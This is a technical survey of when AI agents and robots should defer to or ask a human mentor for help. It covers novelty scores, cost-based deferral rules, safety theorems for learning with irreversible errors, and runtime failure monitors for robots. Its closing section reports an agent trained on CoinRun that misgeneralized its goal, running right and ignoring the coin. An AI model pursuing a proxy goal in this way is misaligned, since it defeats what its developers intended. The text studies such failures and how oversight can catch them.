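On ImageNet, with no unfamiliar data to learn from, the plug-in trigger with the residual had the lowest cost on five of eight unfamiliar sets. On ImageNet-O, which researchers built to fool a classifier, its cost was 0.378, compared with 0.325 for softmax. Li, Sha and colleagues later retested both methods with a vision transformer trained on ImageNet and found no gain. For new classes very different from the familiar ones, the AURC was 9.8% for softmax and 10.2% for the best versions of SIRC and the plug-in trigger. On CIFAR-100, the same comparison gave 36.8% for softmax,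 35.0% for SIRC and 35.7% for the plug-in trigger. The theory is sound, but with the novelty scores now available, gains are likely to be modest, and it is worth checking for losses.

Synthetic examples can stand in for unfamiliar data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) describes a language model, Llama-2 7B, trained to classify text as negative, positive or unfamiliar, with generated text as the unfamiliar examples. On pairs of closely similar data sets, it made fewer errors on accepted inputs than methods using the usual scores. As with Open Images, the benefit should depend on how closely the synthetic text resembles what the agent later receives.

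### When the agent can get unfamiliar inputs right

All these experiments apply the same penalty to every unfamiliar input that the agent accepts. That is reasonable for a frog shown to a classifier of cats and dogs, but wrong for the bright cat, which the network labels correctly. Deferring on an unfamiliar input also requires a human to look at it.

To correct both assumptions, let e(x) be the probability that the model gets x wrong if x is unfamiliar, put it in place of c, and charge d for every deferral. The costs become

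acting: (1 − π) × p_in(x) × r(x) + π × p_out(x) × e(x)

deferring: [(1 − π) × p_in(x) + π × p_out(x)] × d

The bracket in the second line is the overall density of x. Dividing both lines by it turns the densities into probabilities. If w(x) is the probability that x is unfamiliar, the agent should defer when

(1 − w(x)) × r(x) + w(x) × e(x) > d

The left side is the probability that the agent gets x wrong, so this is Chow's rule applied to familiar and unfamiliar inputs together. Novelty affects the decision only by shifting the estimate of error from r towards e.

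The input with r = 0.05 and g = 2 has an 18% chance of being unfamiliar. If unfamiliar inputs of this kind belong to new classes, e is 1 and the overall chance of error is 22%, so with d = 0.2 the agent should defer. If they are shifted images that the model gets wrong 10% of the time, e is 0.1 and the overall chance of error is 6%, so with the same d the agent should act.

Rearranging the inequality into the earlier form gives

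r(x) + [π/(1 − π)] × (e(x) − d) × g(x) > d

When e is less than d, the weight on novelty is negative, so unfamiliarity becomes a reason to act. Franc and colleagues' 2023 formula can include a penalty for deferring on unfamiliar inputs, but it requires that penalty to be smaller than the one for accepting them, which rules this case out.

Guérin and colleagues left open how bright a photograph must be before a trigger should treat it as unfamiliar. The corrected rule also settles this, using the error rate at each level of brightening, so nobody has to decide which images count as out-of-distribution. Their network got 19.6% of images wrong at the first level, 44.8% at the second and 62.1% at the third. Suppose an agent can recognise each level but cannot tell which images within it are hard. If an error is five times as bad as a deferral, d is 0.2, so the agent should act at the first level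 and defer at the other two. If an error is ten times as bad, it should defer at all three.

Heng and Soh, whose ideal score likewise does not depend on whether an input is familiar, tested SIRC under covariate shift. With a CLIP model, its average AURC was 14.8%, worse than the 8.4% for softmax alone. But SIRC was already much worse on unshifted ImageNet images (16.3% against 9.1%), so the shift cannot be the main reason for the gap. With the EVA classifier, the averages were much closer, at 5.9% for SIRC and 5.4% for softmax. These results suggest that an ill-suited second score can do harm, but they do not isolate the effect of penalising shifted images that the model gets right.

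### Why the agent may still need a novelty score

Chow's rule needs the agent's overall chance of error, but a classifier usually provides only an estimate of r, the chance of error if the input is familiar. Even a perfect value of r can be badly misleading when the input is novel.

In their 2023 preprint of the same title, Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues trace the problem to the way a classifier rescales probabilities. Suppose a picture has a 90% chance of showing something from a new class, a 9.9% chance of showing a cat and a 0.1% chance of showing a dog. A perfect classifier of cats and dogs leaves out the new class and rescales the other two probabilities to add up to one, so it outputs "cat" with 99% confidence. Its r is 1%, but its actual chance of error is just over 90%, and detecting the difference requires an estimate of w.

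Another weakness of real estimates of r is that engineers can fit and check them only on familiar data, where they can compare stated probabilities with observed errors. Far from those data, the classifier's formula may still return near-certainty, as it did for the measurement far outside the two bell curves. A novelty score can indicate that the agent has left the region where its confidence has been tested.

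How strongly the agent should respond to the warning depends on e, which an engineer can learn only from outcomes on unfamiliar inputs. Without such outcomes, the cautious choice is to set e to 1, which treats every unfamiliar input as a certain failure and gives a two-term rule with a fixed weight of π(1 − d)/(1 − π) on g. As people check the agent's answers on unfamiliar inputs, the engineer can replace the 1 with a measured error rate for each kind of input, and the agent can stop deferring on the kinds it handles well.

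## When asking in unfamiliar states is provably safe

An engineer can measure an agent's error rate on unfamiliar inputs only by letting it make some errors, or by having a person check its answers before they take effect. Letting it make errors is unacceptable when an error means a crash or a botched operation. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) develops the second option and provides the strongest theoretical case for a novelty trigger. It proves that, under certain assumptions, an agent can learn safely in a world with irreversible errors if it asks for help whenever its situation is unfamiliar.

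### Heaven or Hell

Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two possible actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Nothing the agent has observed distinguishes them, so it can only guess, and the result is permanent. A failure predictor cannot help, because it learns from records of past failures and this agent cannot recover from its first. Xie and colleagues trained robots to recognise irreversible states, but the robots could learn from such states only because someone reset the environment afterwards.

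Most theories of learning by trial and error avoid the problem of irreversible errors by assuming that the agent can recover from any error, or that someone resets it periodically. Others assume that it knows in advance which actions are unsafe. A less obvious way to avoid the problem is to judge the agent only on the states it reaches. By that standard, an agent trapped where every action is equally bad performs perfectly, even if its own error put it there.

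Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent's total reward with that of a mentor who starts in the same state. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, the agent falls further behind at every later step. The agent can also defer to the mentor. When it asks, the mentor shows what they would do in the current state, so the agent can learn to avoid a dangerous action without trying it.

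### How the agent decides when to ask

The method describes each state by n numbers, so that any two states have a distance between them. The engineer chooses a threshold distance ε, and the agent starts with an empty memory. At each step, the agent

1. observes its current state s;
2. proposes an action a, using the policy it has learned so far;
3. searches its memory for the nearest state in which the mentor took action a;
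4. carries out a if that state is at most ε away;
5. otherwise asks the mentor, takes the mentor's action, and stores the state and the action in its memory.

If the memory contains no state in which the mentor took action a, the agent asks.

Suppose the state is a single number, ε is 0.1, and the agent remembers that the mentor braked at 0.20 and drove on at 0.50. If the agent is at 0.25 and proposes to brake, the nearest precedent is 0.05 away, so it brakes without asking. If it proposes to drive on, the nearest precedent is 0.25 away, so it asks. An ordinary novelty detector would give the same score in both cases, because its score depends only on the state. This trigger measures how unfamiliar the proposed action is near that state.

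The proposals come from a separate learning method. In Plaut and colleagues' concrete version, the agent assigns weights to many candidate policies and picks one policy's recommendation at random, with probability proportional to its weight. It also asks the mentor at randomly chosen steps and reduces the weight of every policy whose recommendation differs from the answer. These random checks also happen in familiar states, but there they only train the policy, and the agent carries out its own proposal even if the mentor has just shown a different action. The proof doesn't require the agent to act on the answer in these cases, though in practice an engineer would surely let it.

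### Why a single unaided step is cheap

Let μ(s, a) be the probability that action a avoids catastrophe in state s, and let m(s) be the mentor's action there. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization. This means that some constant L exists such that, for any two states s and s′,

|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L × ‖s − s′‖

where ‖s − s′‖ is the distance between the states. (This L has nothing to do with the labour cost in the cost rule.) In other words, if the agent does in s what the mentor did in s′, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from the mentor's by at most L times the distance. A doctor's decision about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, for example, should be nearly as safe for a similar spot of 3.1 mm.

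When the agent asks because a state is unfamiliar, it copies the mentor and loses nothing. When it acts on its own proposal a, its memory contains a state s′ at most ε away in which the mentor also took a. Therefore

μ(s, a) = μ(s, m(s′)) ≥ μ(s, m(s)) − Lε

and the step adds at most Lε to the risk. If L is 1 and ε is 0.001, that is a tenth of a percentage point.

The novelty trigger keeps the loss from each mistake small, but over a million steps, losses of 0.001 could add up to 1,000, which would make catastrophe almost certain. The proof therefore also needs a limit on how often the agent's proposal differs from the mentor's action. The policy-learning method and its random checks provide that limit, as the agent's growing competence keeps mistakes rare.

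### What the theorems guarantee

Plaut and colleagues set ε to T^(−1/(n+1)), where T is the number of steps in the run. Up to constant factors, they prove that

added risk of catastrophe ≤ L × T^(−1/(2n+2)) × (d log T + 1/σ)

number of questions ≤ T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) × (d + 1/σ + Dⁿ)

The added risk is relative to the mentor's own risk. The VC dimension d measures the complexity of the set of policies that the mentor might be following. It is the largest number of states to which those policies can assign two actions in every possible combination. The number σ, between 0 and 1, is smaller when the environment can concentrate on a few states. Dⁿ is the average of the nth power of the largest distance between states in a run.

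As T grows, the first bound approaches zero. The second grows more slowly than T, so the share of steps on which the agent asks also approaches zero. Although risk only accumulates during a run, a longer run can have a lower total risk because the engineer chooses ε to suit the run's length. An agent with a longer run ahead of it is therefore stricter from the first step.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of dimensions rises. The table ignores constants and the factors in brackets.

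| Dimensions (n) | ε for a million steps | Questions in a million steps | Run length at which the agent asks on 10% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 32,000 | 10 thousand |
| 2 | 0.01 | 100,000 | 1 million |
| 10 | 0.28 | 534,000 | 10²² |

With 500 dimensions, not many for an image classifier's features, the agent would ask on about 986,000 of the million steps. An earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), had a weaker bound of T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), which gives 100,000 questions in one dimension and 720,000 in ten.

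Unfamiliar states account for only some of these questions. When the agent asks even though its proposal is right, the state must be more than ε from every stored state with the same mentor action. Only about (D/ε)ⁿ such states fit in the space. If D is 1, that allows about 1,000 questions per action in one dimension and 285,000 in ten. The random checks number about 32,000 and 534,000, so they make up most of the totals in the table. But if D is 2, the limit on questions about unfamiliar states in ten dimensions is 1,024 times higher, far more than the million steps in the run, so it no longer guarantees anything.

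The bound on risk is also loose. In one dimension, with L, d and σ all equal to 1, it is about 0.47 after a million steps, even before including any hidden constants. In ten dimensions it is about 7.9, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

For one-dimensional states, Plaut, Zhu and Russell give a simpler method with no hidden constants. The agent divides the line into short intervals, asks once in each interval it enters, and repeats the mentor's answer there. After using an interval many times, it splits the interval in half and asks again in any half that contains no earlier question. If the states span a length of 1, L is 1, and the mentor takes one action below some point and another above it, the agent can take a million steps with at most 50,000 questions and an added risk of at most 4%. The method needs no learned policy, so it is closer to a pure novelty trigger.

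An agent could be safe by doing nothing useful, so the main theorem of Plaut and colleagues shows that the average gap per step between the mentor's reward and the agent's also approaches zero. The gap arises partly because the agent chooses worse actions than the mentor would in the same states, and partly because it ends up in worse states. If local generalization also holds for the probabilities of what happens next, an unaided action changes those probabilities by at most Lε. Since wrong proposals are rare, the agent's path stays statistically close to the mentor's. Earlier guarantees of this kind, by Maillard and colleagues and by Kosoy, covered only a finite number of states, so an agent with enough time could ask about every one.

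### What the assumptions demand

The local generalization assumption rules out serious failures in familiar states. For example, suppose every action is either safe or fatal, so that μ is always 1 or 0, and the mentor always acts safely. If the mentor's action in s′ would be fatal in s, the left side of the inequality is 1, so the two states must be at least 1/L apart. The assumption therefore excludes environments where a small change in state can make the mentor's safe action fatal.

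Real classifiers offer no such assurance. A network may mislabel a familiar frog because its features lie close to those of a cat. If that error were fatal, the theorem would apply only if every frog were at least 1/L from every cat. Plaut and colleagues argue that a suitable description of the states would ensure this separation. In their example, if the risk of cancer rises abruptly for spots above 3 mm, then spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm are not really similar, so a good description would place them far apart. But such a description must already reflect where the danger lies, and finding that out is much of the purpose of a competence estimate.

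The assumption is easier to defend when risks change gradually. If the risk of any fixed action differs between two states by at most L times the distance between them, and the mentor always takes the safest action, then local generalization follows with a constant of 2L. The risk of the mentor's action in s′ is at most L times the distance higher in s than in s′. In s′, that action is at least as safe as the one the mentor would take in s, whose risk is at most L times the distance higher in s′ than in s.

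The agent doesn't need to know L or the full description of the states, but it must be able to compute the distance to the nearest relevant state in its memory. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect OOD detector, which they acknowledge is a major open problem. The distances that practical novelty scores use can be badly wrong. For example, an agent that relied on the features of Li, Lu and colleagues' small classifier would treat a dog as a familiar cat. Experiments are needed to determine how much protection remains with an imperfect detector.

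The mentor must also perform well, because the theorems only guarantee that the agent does nearly as well as the mentor. If a mentor has a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophe at each step, the chance of getting through a million steps without one is only about 0.005%. An agent that matches this mentor adds almost no risk but is still almost certain to fail. Plaut, Zhu and Russell argue that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if there isn't one, it may be better not to build the application. The model also assumes that the mentor answers before the agent has to act. In practice answers can come late, as when a backlog among remote workers delayed Waymo's taxis.

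Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use. It asks many questions, requires exact distances, and needs a lot of computation to prepare the candidate policies. They suggest that starting from an existing data set could greatly reduce the number of questions, because the mentor would no longer have to cover the whole space. Most real agents start with such data, so the figures for ten dimensions may be too pessimistic for them.

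### What is impossible without the assumptions

Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that local generalization is not enough to guarantee safety if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. In that case, any agent that asks on a vanishing share of steps has a worst-case added risk approaching 100%, even though the mentor is perfectly safe.

The proof divides the numbers from 0 to 1 into equal sections. In each section, a coin toss determines which of two actions is safe. The other action is slightly risky in the middle of the section and safe at its edges, so local generalization holds. The agent learns nothing about one section from an answer in another. Suppose an agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps, with about 31,600 sections and L equal to 1. It asks no questions in at least 30,600 sections, and it chooses the wrong action in about half of those. Each wrong choice adds a risk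 of at most 1 in 63,000, but together they leave the agent with only about a 2% chance of avoiding catastrophe. The positive theorem therefore needs a limit on the complexity of the mentor's policy, because without one the agent cannot learn to make good proposals, and even very small risks add up.

The other impossibility result keeps the policy simple and drops local generalization. The mentor takes one action in one short section of the line and another action everywhere else, and any departure from the mentor's choice is fatal. With the same numbers of sections and questions, the agent has at most about a 3% chance of asking in the special section. About 32 of the million inputs will fall there, so the agent will almost certainly encounter it. If the agent guesses where to use the special action, it will almost certainly choose the wrong section. Its chance of catastrophe is therefore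 about 97%. A detector that measures distance cannot distinguish the special section from the others.

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, remove the mentor. Their agent can either abstain, for a reward of zero, or act, for a reward that is at most 1 and can be arbitrarily negative. Unlike asking, abstaining teaches the agent nothing. Liaw and Plaut assume that acting is beneficial at one familiar point and that its reward changes gradually with distance from there.

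The agent cannot do well if all inputs lie far from the familiar point. Suppose they are all 1,000 away, the run lasts 1,000 steps, and L is 1. Acting may bring a reward of 1 or of −999 each time, so trying once could lose 999, but never trying could forgo 1,000. Liaw and Plaut show that an agent that always acts on its first input, however unfamiliar, can have an infinite expected loss if extreme inputs are common enough. Their algorithm acts only within a trusted region around the familiar point, and stops acting wherever the evidence shows that it is harmful. If the inputs come independently from one fixed distribution, the algorithm's average loss per step approaches zero, but the time this takes grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

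### Learners that know what they know

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) presents an older theory, KWIK learning, that does not use distance. The learner must either answer accurately or say "I don't know". When it says "I don't know", it then observes the right answer, possibly with some noise. A single inaccurate answer means the whole run fails. The aim is to limit how often the learner says "I don't know".

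A simple general method starts with a finite list of hypotheses, one of which is true. For each input, the learner compares the predictions of the remaining hypotheses. If they all match, it gives that answer. If not, it says "I don't know" and crosses out the hypotheses that turn out to be wrong. This removes at least one hypothesis each time, so a learner that starts with N hypotheses says "I don't know" at most N − 1 times.

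In one example, the owner of a bar wants to predict which groups of customers will start a fight. One customer always provokes a fight unless another, a peacemaker, is also there, but the owner doesn't know who they are. Ten customers could fill these two roles in 90 ways, so the owner needs to say "I don't know" at most 89 times. Someone who only memorised past evenings might have to see all 1,024 possible groups.

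The owner can therefore predict correctly for a group that has never met before, because a KWIK learner defers when its remaining hypotheses disagree, not when an input is unfamiliar. It can act on an unfamiliar input that it handles well, as with the bright cat, and defer on one that looks familiar. Its weakness is that it assumes the true hypothesis is on its list. If it isn't, the remaining hypotheses can all agree on a wrong answer, just as the networks in an ensemble can agree on an input from a new class. Li, Littman and Walsh left open how to adapt their theory to that case.

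*Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) treats KWIK learning as the case of the cost rule in which an error is infinitely costly and an abstention is not, so the confidence threshold rises to 100%. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) calls this demand for certainty excessively strong. Suppose exactly one of 2ⁿ possible inputs is positive. A learner allowed one mistake can answer "negative" until it is wrong, and then it knows which input is positive. A KWIK learner may have to say "I don't know" 2ⁿ − 1 times, which is more than a million when n is 20.

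Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum show in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* that allowing a few mistakes can greatly reduce how often a learner must answer "I don't know". If one mistake is allowed and a million hypotheses remain, the learner follows the majority when fewer than 1,000 hypotheses disagree with it, and otherwise answers "I don't know". Each "I don't know" eliminates at least 1,000 hypotheses, and a mistake leaves fewer than 1,000. The learner therefore needs at most about 2,000 such answers instead of 999,999. With two mistakes allowed, the limit falls to 300. This approach requires that the learner can survive the mistakes, however harmful they are. Plaut and colleagues allow many more mistakes but use the distance threshold to limit the harm from each one.

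KWIK learning was designed for agents that treat "I don't know" as a reason to explore rather than to ask for help. *Exploring compact reinforcement-learning representations with linear regression* (2012) explains that such an agent can be built to seek out situations its model can't yet predict. This speeds up learning when every error is recoverable. In Heaven or Hell, it would draw the agent towards an untried action that might lead to Hell, whereas Plaut and colleagues' agent would ask the mentor first.

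## Tests in robots and game-playing agents

The proof that asking in unfamiliar states is safe assumes that the agent can measure exactly how far a state is from those it remembers. Robots and game-playing agents can only approximate this distance, and experiments are needed to show how well the approximations work. Timing also matters more than in tests on photographs, because a robot that drops an object has to carry on from there, while a classifier's mistake on one photograph doesn't affect the next. A request for help can therefore come too late to be useful, even if the trigger correctly predicts that the robot will fail.

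### Asking when a state is novel or risky

In *ThriftyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) describe a robot that learns by imitating a human and hands over control when it needs help. The human then steers the robot for a while, and the robot adds those actions to its training data. A request can therefore rescue the current attempt and reduce the need for later requests.

The robot measures novelty with an ensemble of several copies of its policy (the network that chooses an action in each state), each trained on a different random sample of the human's examples. An action is a list of numbers, such as the distances to move in three directions. The novelty score is the variance of each number across the copies, averaged over the list. As with ensembles of classifiers, strong disagreement suggests that the state is unfamiliar.

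Hoque and colleagues argue that novelty is not enough, because many tasks have bottlenecks that leave little room for error, such as bringing a fork close to a person's mouth. A robot may have learned from plenty of demonstrations of such a move and still often fail at it. They therefore add a learned estimate, Q(s, a), of the robot's prospects of reaching the goal if it takes action a in state s. They train a network on recorded steps so that, as nearly as possible,

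Q(s, a) = 1 if s is a goal state, and γ × Q(s′, a′) otherwise

where s′ is the state that came next, a′ is the action that the robot's current policy would choose there, and γ is a number slightly below 1. A state one step from the goal gets a value near γ, a state two steps away gets a value near γ², and a state from which the robot never arrives gets a value near 0. The risk is 1 − Q.

Q estimates competence but is not calibrated, because γ penalises distance as well as failure. If γ is 0.99, a state from which the robot always succeeds after 100 steps has a Q of 0.37. A state from which it succeeds after ten steps half the time, and otherwise fails, has a higher Q of 0.45. An engineer therefore cannot compare Q with the threshold from the cost rule.

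Hoque and colleagues instead set the thresholds according to how often the human is willing to be interrupted. If that is 1% of steps, each threshold is the 99th percentile of its score over the states the robot has already visited. The robot asks for help when either its novelty score or its risk score exceeds the threshold for that score. Each score has its own 1% allowance, so the total can reach about 2%. In the main experiment, novelty triggered a request on 1.15% of steps and risk on 0.79%.

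A novel state triggers a request for help whatever the estimated risk, so the risk estimate affects the decision only in familiar states. Hoque and colleagues use it this way because it comes from a learned model, which they trust only near the states they trained it on. This is one way to deal with failure predictors that can be confidently wrong on unfamiliar inputs.

The robot takes back control only when its own proposed action is close to the human's and its risk is below the median. This condition is stricter than the one for asking for help, so that control does not pass back and forth every few steps.

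### What each score contributed

In the main test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. Both the grasp and the placement are bottlenecks. Hoque and colleagues first trained every robot on 30 human demonstrations, then gave those that could ask for help 10,000 more steps of practice. They tested each robot 100 times alone and 20 times with a human available. The last two columns give the average number of human actions per successful run.

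| Method | Success alone | Success with help | Human actions, practice | Human actions, test with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThriftyDAgger | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 43.6 | 21.3 |
| Without novelty | 49 of 100 | 12 of 20 | 35.1 | 2.5 |
| Without risk | 49 of 100 | 18 of 20 | 7.8 | 9.8 |
| Human decides when to step in | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 20.3 | 17.1 |

Removing either score lowered the robot's success rate without help by 24 percentage points. When the robot could ask for help, the novelty score mattered more. The robot without a novelty score asked for help only once in every three successful runs and failed in eight of its 20 runs. The robot without a risk score failed only twice, too few failures to show that the risk score made a difference.

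The risk score may also have improved learning for reasons largely unrelated to when the robot asked for help. During practice, ThriftyDAgger and the version without the risk score made about the same number of requests per run (0.88 and 0.99). But the risk score also helps decide when the robot takes back control, and the human took about 50 actions per request with it and about eight without it. ThriftyDAgger therefore had far more human examples to learn from, which alone could explain much of its advantage.

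In a separate study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots doing the ring task, and played a card-matching game whenever no robot needed them. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks and requested help 7.9 times, and the participants found 33 pairs of cards. The next best trigger, LazyDAgger, requests help when it predicts that the robot's action will differ too much from the human's. It led to 5.1 completed tasks, 10 requests and 21 pairs. When participants skipped the game, watched all three robots and decided for themselves when to step in, the robots also completed 5.1 tasks.

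ThriftyDAgger evidently chose better moments to hand over control than a person watching three robots at once. The study did not include the versions without the novelty score or without the risk score, so it does not show which score was responsible. The method also worked on a physical surgical robot routing a cable around four pegs. The robot succeeded in 12 of 15 trials alone and in all 15 with human help.

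### Requests in runs that would have succeeded

A trigger that fires when either of two scores is high tends to interrupt more successful runs than one that uses a single score with the same threshold. *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) tested ThriftyDAgger on a physical robot arm controlled by a large pretrained model and found that the method often triggered requests for help during runs that were going well.

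They compared it with two other triggers. Diff-DAgger uses the error of the robot's action generator on the action it has just proposed as a sign of uncertainty. Their own method, Reward-DAgger, uses a separate model to estimate from the camera images and the written instruction how much of the task is complete, on a scale from 0 to 1. It measures neither novelty nor uncertainty. The robot asks for help if this estimate has fallen steadily over the last 75 readings, by at least 0.05 from its peak, or has shown no upward trend over the last 225.

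Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık report each trigger's return on human effort, which is the success rate with help divided by one plus the share of runs in which the robot asked. They ran each test 20 times, so the underlying counts can be worked out. The table shows these counts for the task of taking a towel and a screwdriver out of a basket, after the robot had gone through two rounds of learning from human corrections.

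| Trigger | Successes alone | Successes with help | Runs with a request | Return on human effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThriftyDAgger | 16 | 18 | 12 | 0.563 |
| Diff-DAgger | 16 | 17 | 2 | 0.773 |
| Reward-DAgger | 18 | 20 | 6 | 0.769 |

ThriftyDAgger's 12 requests saved two runs. Only four runs would have failed without help, so at least eight of the requests were needless. Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık say that their trigger rarely fired during successful runs, but by the same reasoning at least four of its six requests were needless too. The combined measure in the table is also not very informative, since Diff-DAgger and Reward-DAgger have almost the same return although one left three failures and the other none. Which is better depends on how bad a failure is compared with a request.

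These samples are small and come from the developers of a competing method. In their simulations, with 150 test runs per task, Reward-DAgger's best balanced accuracy was at least 0.96 on each of four tasks, higher than that of any other trigger they tested, including *SAFE* and logpZO.

### Requiring both signals

A robot can avoid needless requests for help by asking only when two warning signs appear together. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) propose FIPER, which raises an alarm if and only if the robot's recent observations are unfamiliar and its planned actions are uncertain.

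FIPER measures unfamiliarity with two networks that both receive the robot's encoded camera images. The first has fixed random weights, and the second learns to reproduce the first one's outputs on observations from successful runs. Their outputs should be close on familiar observations and further apart on unfamiliar ones.

To measure uncertainty, the robot generates many possible plans for its next few movements and computes their entropy at each future time step. If the robot can pass an obstacle on either side, it may generate two very different sets of good plans. Their variance would be misleadingly high, but their entropy stays low as long as the plans form tight clusters. FIPER adds up each score over a short window of recent steps because robots often recover from a single odd observation.

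Römer and colleagues set both thresholds using only successful runs, 50 per task in simulation and ten on real robots. They tested the alarms on five tasks, including stacking blocks, folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair. They caused failures by changing details such as the size of the blocks. FIPER's balanced accuracy averaged 0.78, compared with 0.67 for its novelty score alone, 0.74 for its uncertainty score alone and 0.69 for logpZO.

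The benefit of combining the novelty and uncertainty scores varied greatly between tasks. In the chair task, each score alone reached 0.80 and the two together reached 0.96. In a task where the robot pushes a T-shaped block, the novelty score flagged nearly every run within the first 2% of the available time and reached only 0.55. The uncertainty score alone reached 0.71, and adding the novelty score did not improve that result.

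Römer and colleagues also tried raising an alarm when either score was high, as ThriftyDAgger does with novelty and risk. The table compares the two rules, each tested with a constant threshold and with one that changes during a run.

| Alarm when | Threshold | Failures caught | Successes not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| both scores are high | changing | 91% | 65% |
| either score is high | changing | 100% | 5% |
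| both scores are high | constant | 59% | 87% |
| either score is high | constant | 93% | 43% |

With the changing threshold, the "either" rule flagged almost everything. The best version of the "both" rule still flagged about a third of successful runs. FIPER's conformal guarantee limits false alarms on familiar successful runs, but it does not cover the changing threshold used to get this result.

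The "both" rule suits an agent that copes well with many unfamiliar situations, because the agent does not ask for help while its planned actions are clear. The bright cat should be handled this way. But the rule also prevents the robot from asking when it is uncertain in a familiar situation or confidently wrong in an unfamiliar one. Under the two-term rule for novelty and expected error, however, either term alone can justify deferral if it is high enough. Römer and colleagues recommend the "either" rule when a failure could endanger people or damage expensive equipment, which agrees with the cost rule.

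Seligmann and colleagues chose the "either" rule for VLA-FAIL, which combines a distance in feature space with a check on the robot's plans. The robot plans a sequence of movements, carries out the first few and plans again, so consecutive plans overlap. Persistent disagreement in the overlap suggests the robot is in trouble. In tests on six real tasks, the plan check worked well when failing robots made rapid, jerky movements. The feature distance worked better when the robots repeated the same action in a loop or fell back on default movements that did not fit the situation.

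Combining the feature check with the plan check did not always improve accuracy. With one robot model in simulation, the area under the precision–recall curve averaged 0.96 for the plan check alone and 0.94 for the combination, but the combination generally caught failures earlier. The combination can still miss failures in which both the features and the plans look normal, such as when a robot confidently stops or ignores its instruction.

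### How often unfamiliar runs fail

In *VLA-Scope*, Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) measured how often novelty leads to failure in a robot. They ran the robot model OpenVLA 1,400 times in simulation, each time changing one of seven things, such as the camera angle, the lighting or the wording of the instruction. The robot succeeded in 751 runs and failed in 649. A perfect novelty detector would have flagged all 1,400 runs, so 54% of its requests for help would have been needless.

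The failure rate was 27.5% when the objects were laid out differently and 77.5% when the camera had moved. If a robot can recognise only the kind of change, then by the cost rule it should ask about a moved camera if a failure is more than 1.3 times as bad as a request, but about a new layout only if a failure is more than 3.6 times as bad.

VLA-Scope estimates the risk of failure only when a run seems unfamiliar. A classifier first judges this from the initial image and instruction, and identifies what kind of change has occurred. A failure predictor then combines the kind of change with the robot's movements so far and its internal features. In runs of up to 220 actions, the predictor's AUROC rose from 0.69 after ten actions to 0.85 after 60. The kind of change alone gave only 0.67 after 60 actions, so most of the useful evidence came from the movements and internal features.

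The system loses some of this benefit because its novelty test classed 216 of the 1,400 changed runs as familiar, and 45 of these ended in failure. Runs classed as familiar get no risk score, so they cannot trigger a request for help, however badly they go. The same is true of failures on runs that really are familiar. ThriftyDAgger instead estimates risk in familiar states, and novelty alone is enough to trigger a request. VLA-Scope's predictor can estimate risk in unfamiliar runs because Zhu and colleagues trained it on the outcomes of such runs. ThriftyDAgger does not require that training data.

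Their results also show how much a trigger's error rate depends on whether the robot acts on the first alarm. With a threshold of 0.5, the risk score after exactly 60 actions flagged 71% of failures and 13% of successes. But by then the score had crossed the threshold at least once in 84% of failures and 51% of successes, so a robot that hands over at the first crossing would interrupt about half of its successful runs. Measuring accuracy at a fixed time can make such a trigger look much better than it would be in use.

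### Asking too late

Waiting for more evidence reduces false alarms but delays the request for help. Reward-DAgger requests help only after detecting a lack of progress, so a robot may first miss the same grasp repeatedly for several seconds. Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that their trigger reacts only after a failure has begun to show, which limits its use where failures are dangerous or hard to undo. *EqC* (2026) reports that some of Diff-DAgger's alarms in block stacking and garment folding also came late, after the robot had knocked over the blocks or badly bunched the fabric.

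If the robot also learns from the human's actions, asking too early is also a problem. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TimelyDAgger*, point out that an early handover fills the new training data with actions the robot could already perform, while a late one may leave out the part it most needs to learn. Their robot adjusts its threshold by comparing the human's first few actions with its own. It lowers the threshold if the human begins by reversing the robot's last movement, which means the request came too late, and raises it if the human does what the robot would have done anyway. This labels each request roughly without anyone having to judge it.

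An agent trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin, is a starker example of asking for help late. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained the agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then tested it on levels where the coin could be anywhere. The agent had learned to run right, not to collect the coin, so it ignored coins along the way. This failure is called goal misgeneralization. The agent remains skilful but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

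The agent could ask for help at any step, and a second agent, trained on the test levels, would choose the action for that step. Trinh and colleagues tried five triggers based on the agent's output, such as the probability of its most likely action and the entropy over all actions. With each trigger, the agent did better than when it never asked for help. But it asked mostly when it reached the wall at the far right, where the coin had been in training, and seldom when it reached the coin itself.

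The output scores measured the agent's confidence in its next move. That confidence was justifiably high in the middle of a level, because the agent had learned to run and jump to the right. It dropped only when the agent reached the wall and the level did not end. By then the agent had passed the coin, and the human or agent who took over would have had to lead it back.

### Asking at random

Trinh and colleagues next tried a novelty detector, Deep SVDD, trained on observations from the original levels. One version used the raw image and did only slightly better than the output scores. They suggest that the coin takes up too few pixels to stand out from the monsters and varied backgrounds. Another version used the agent's internal features and did better, but its requests had no apparent connection to the coin.

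They compared all of these triggers with asking at random, with the same probability at every step. When the agents asked equally often, asking at random worked significantly better than the output scores and about as well as the best version of Deep SVDD.

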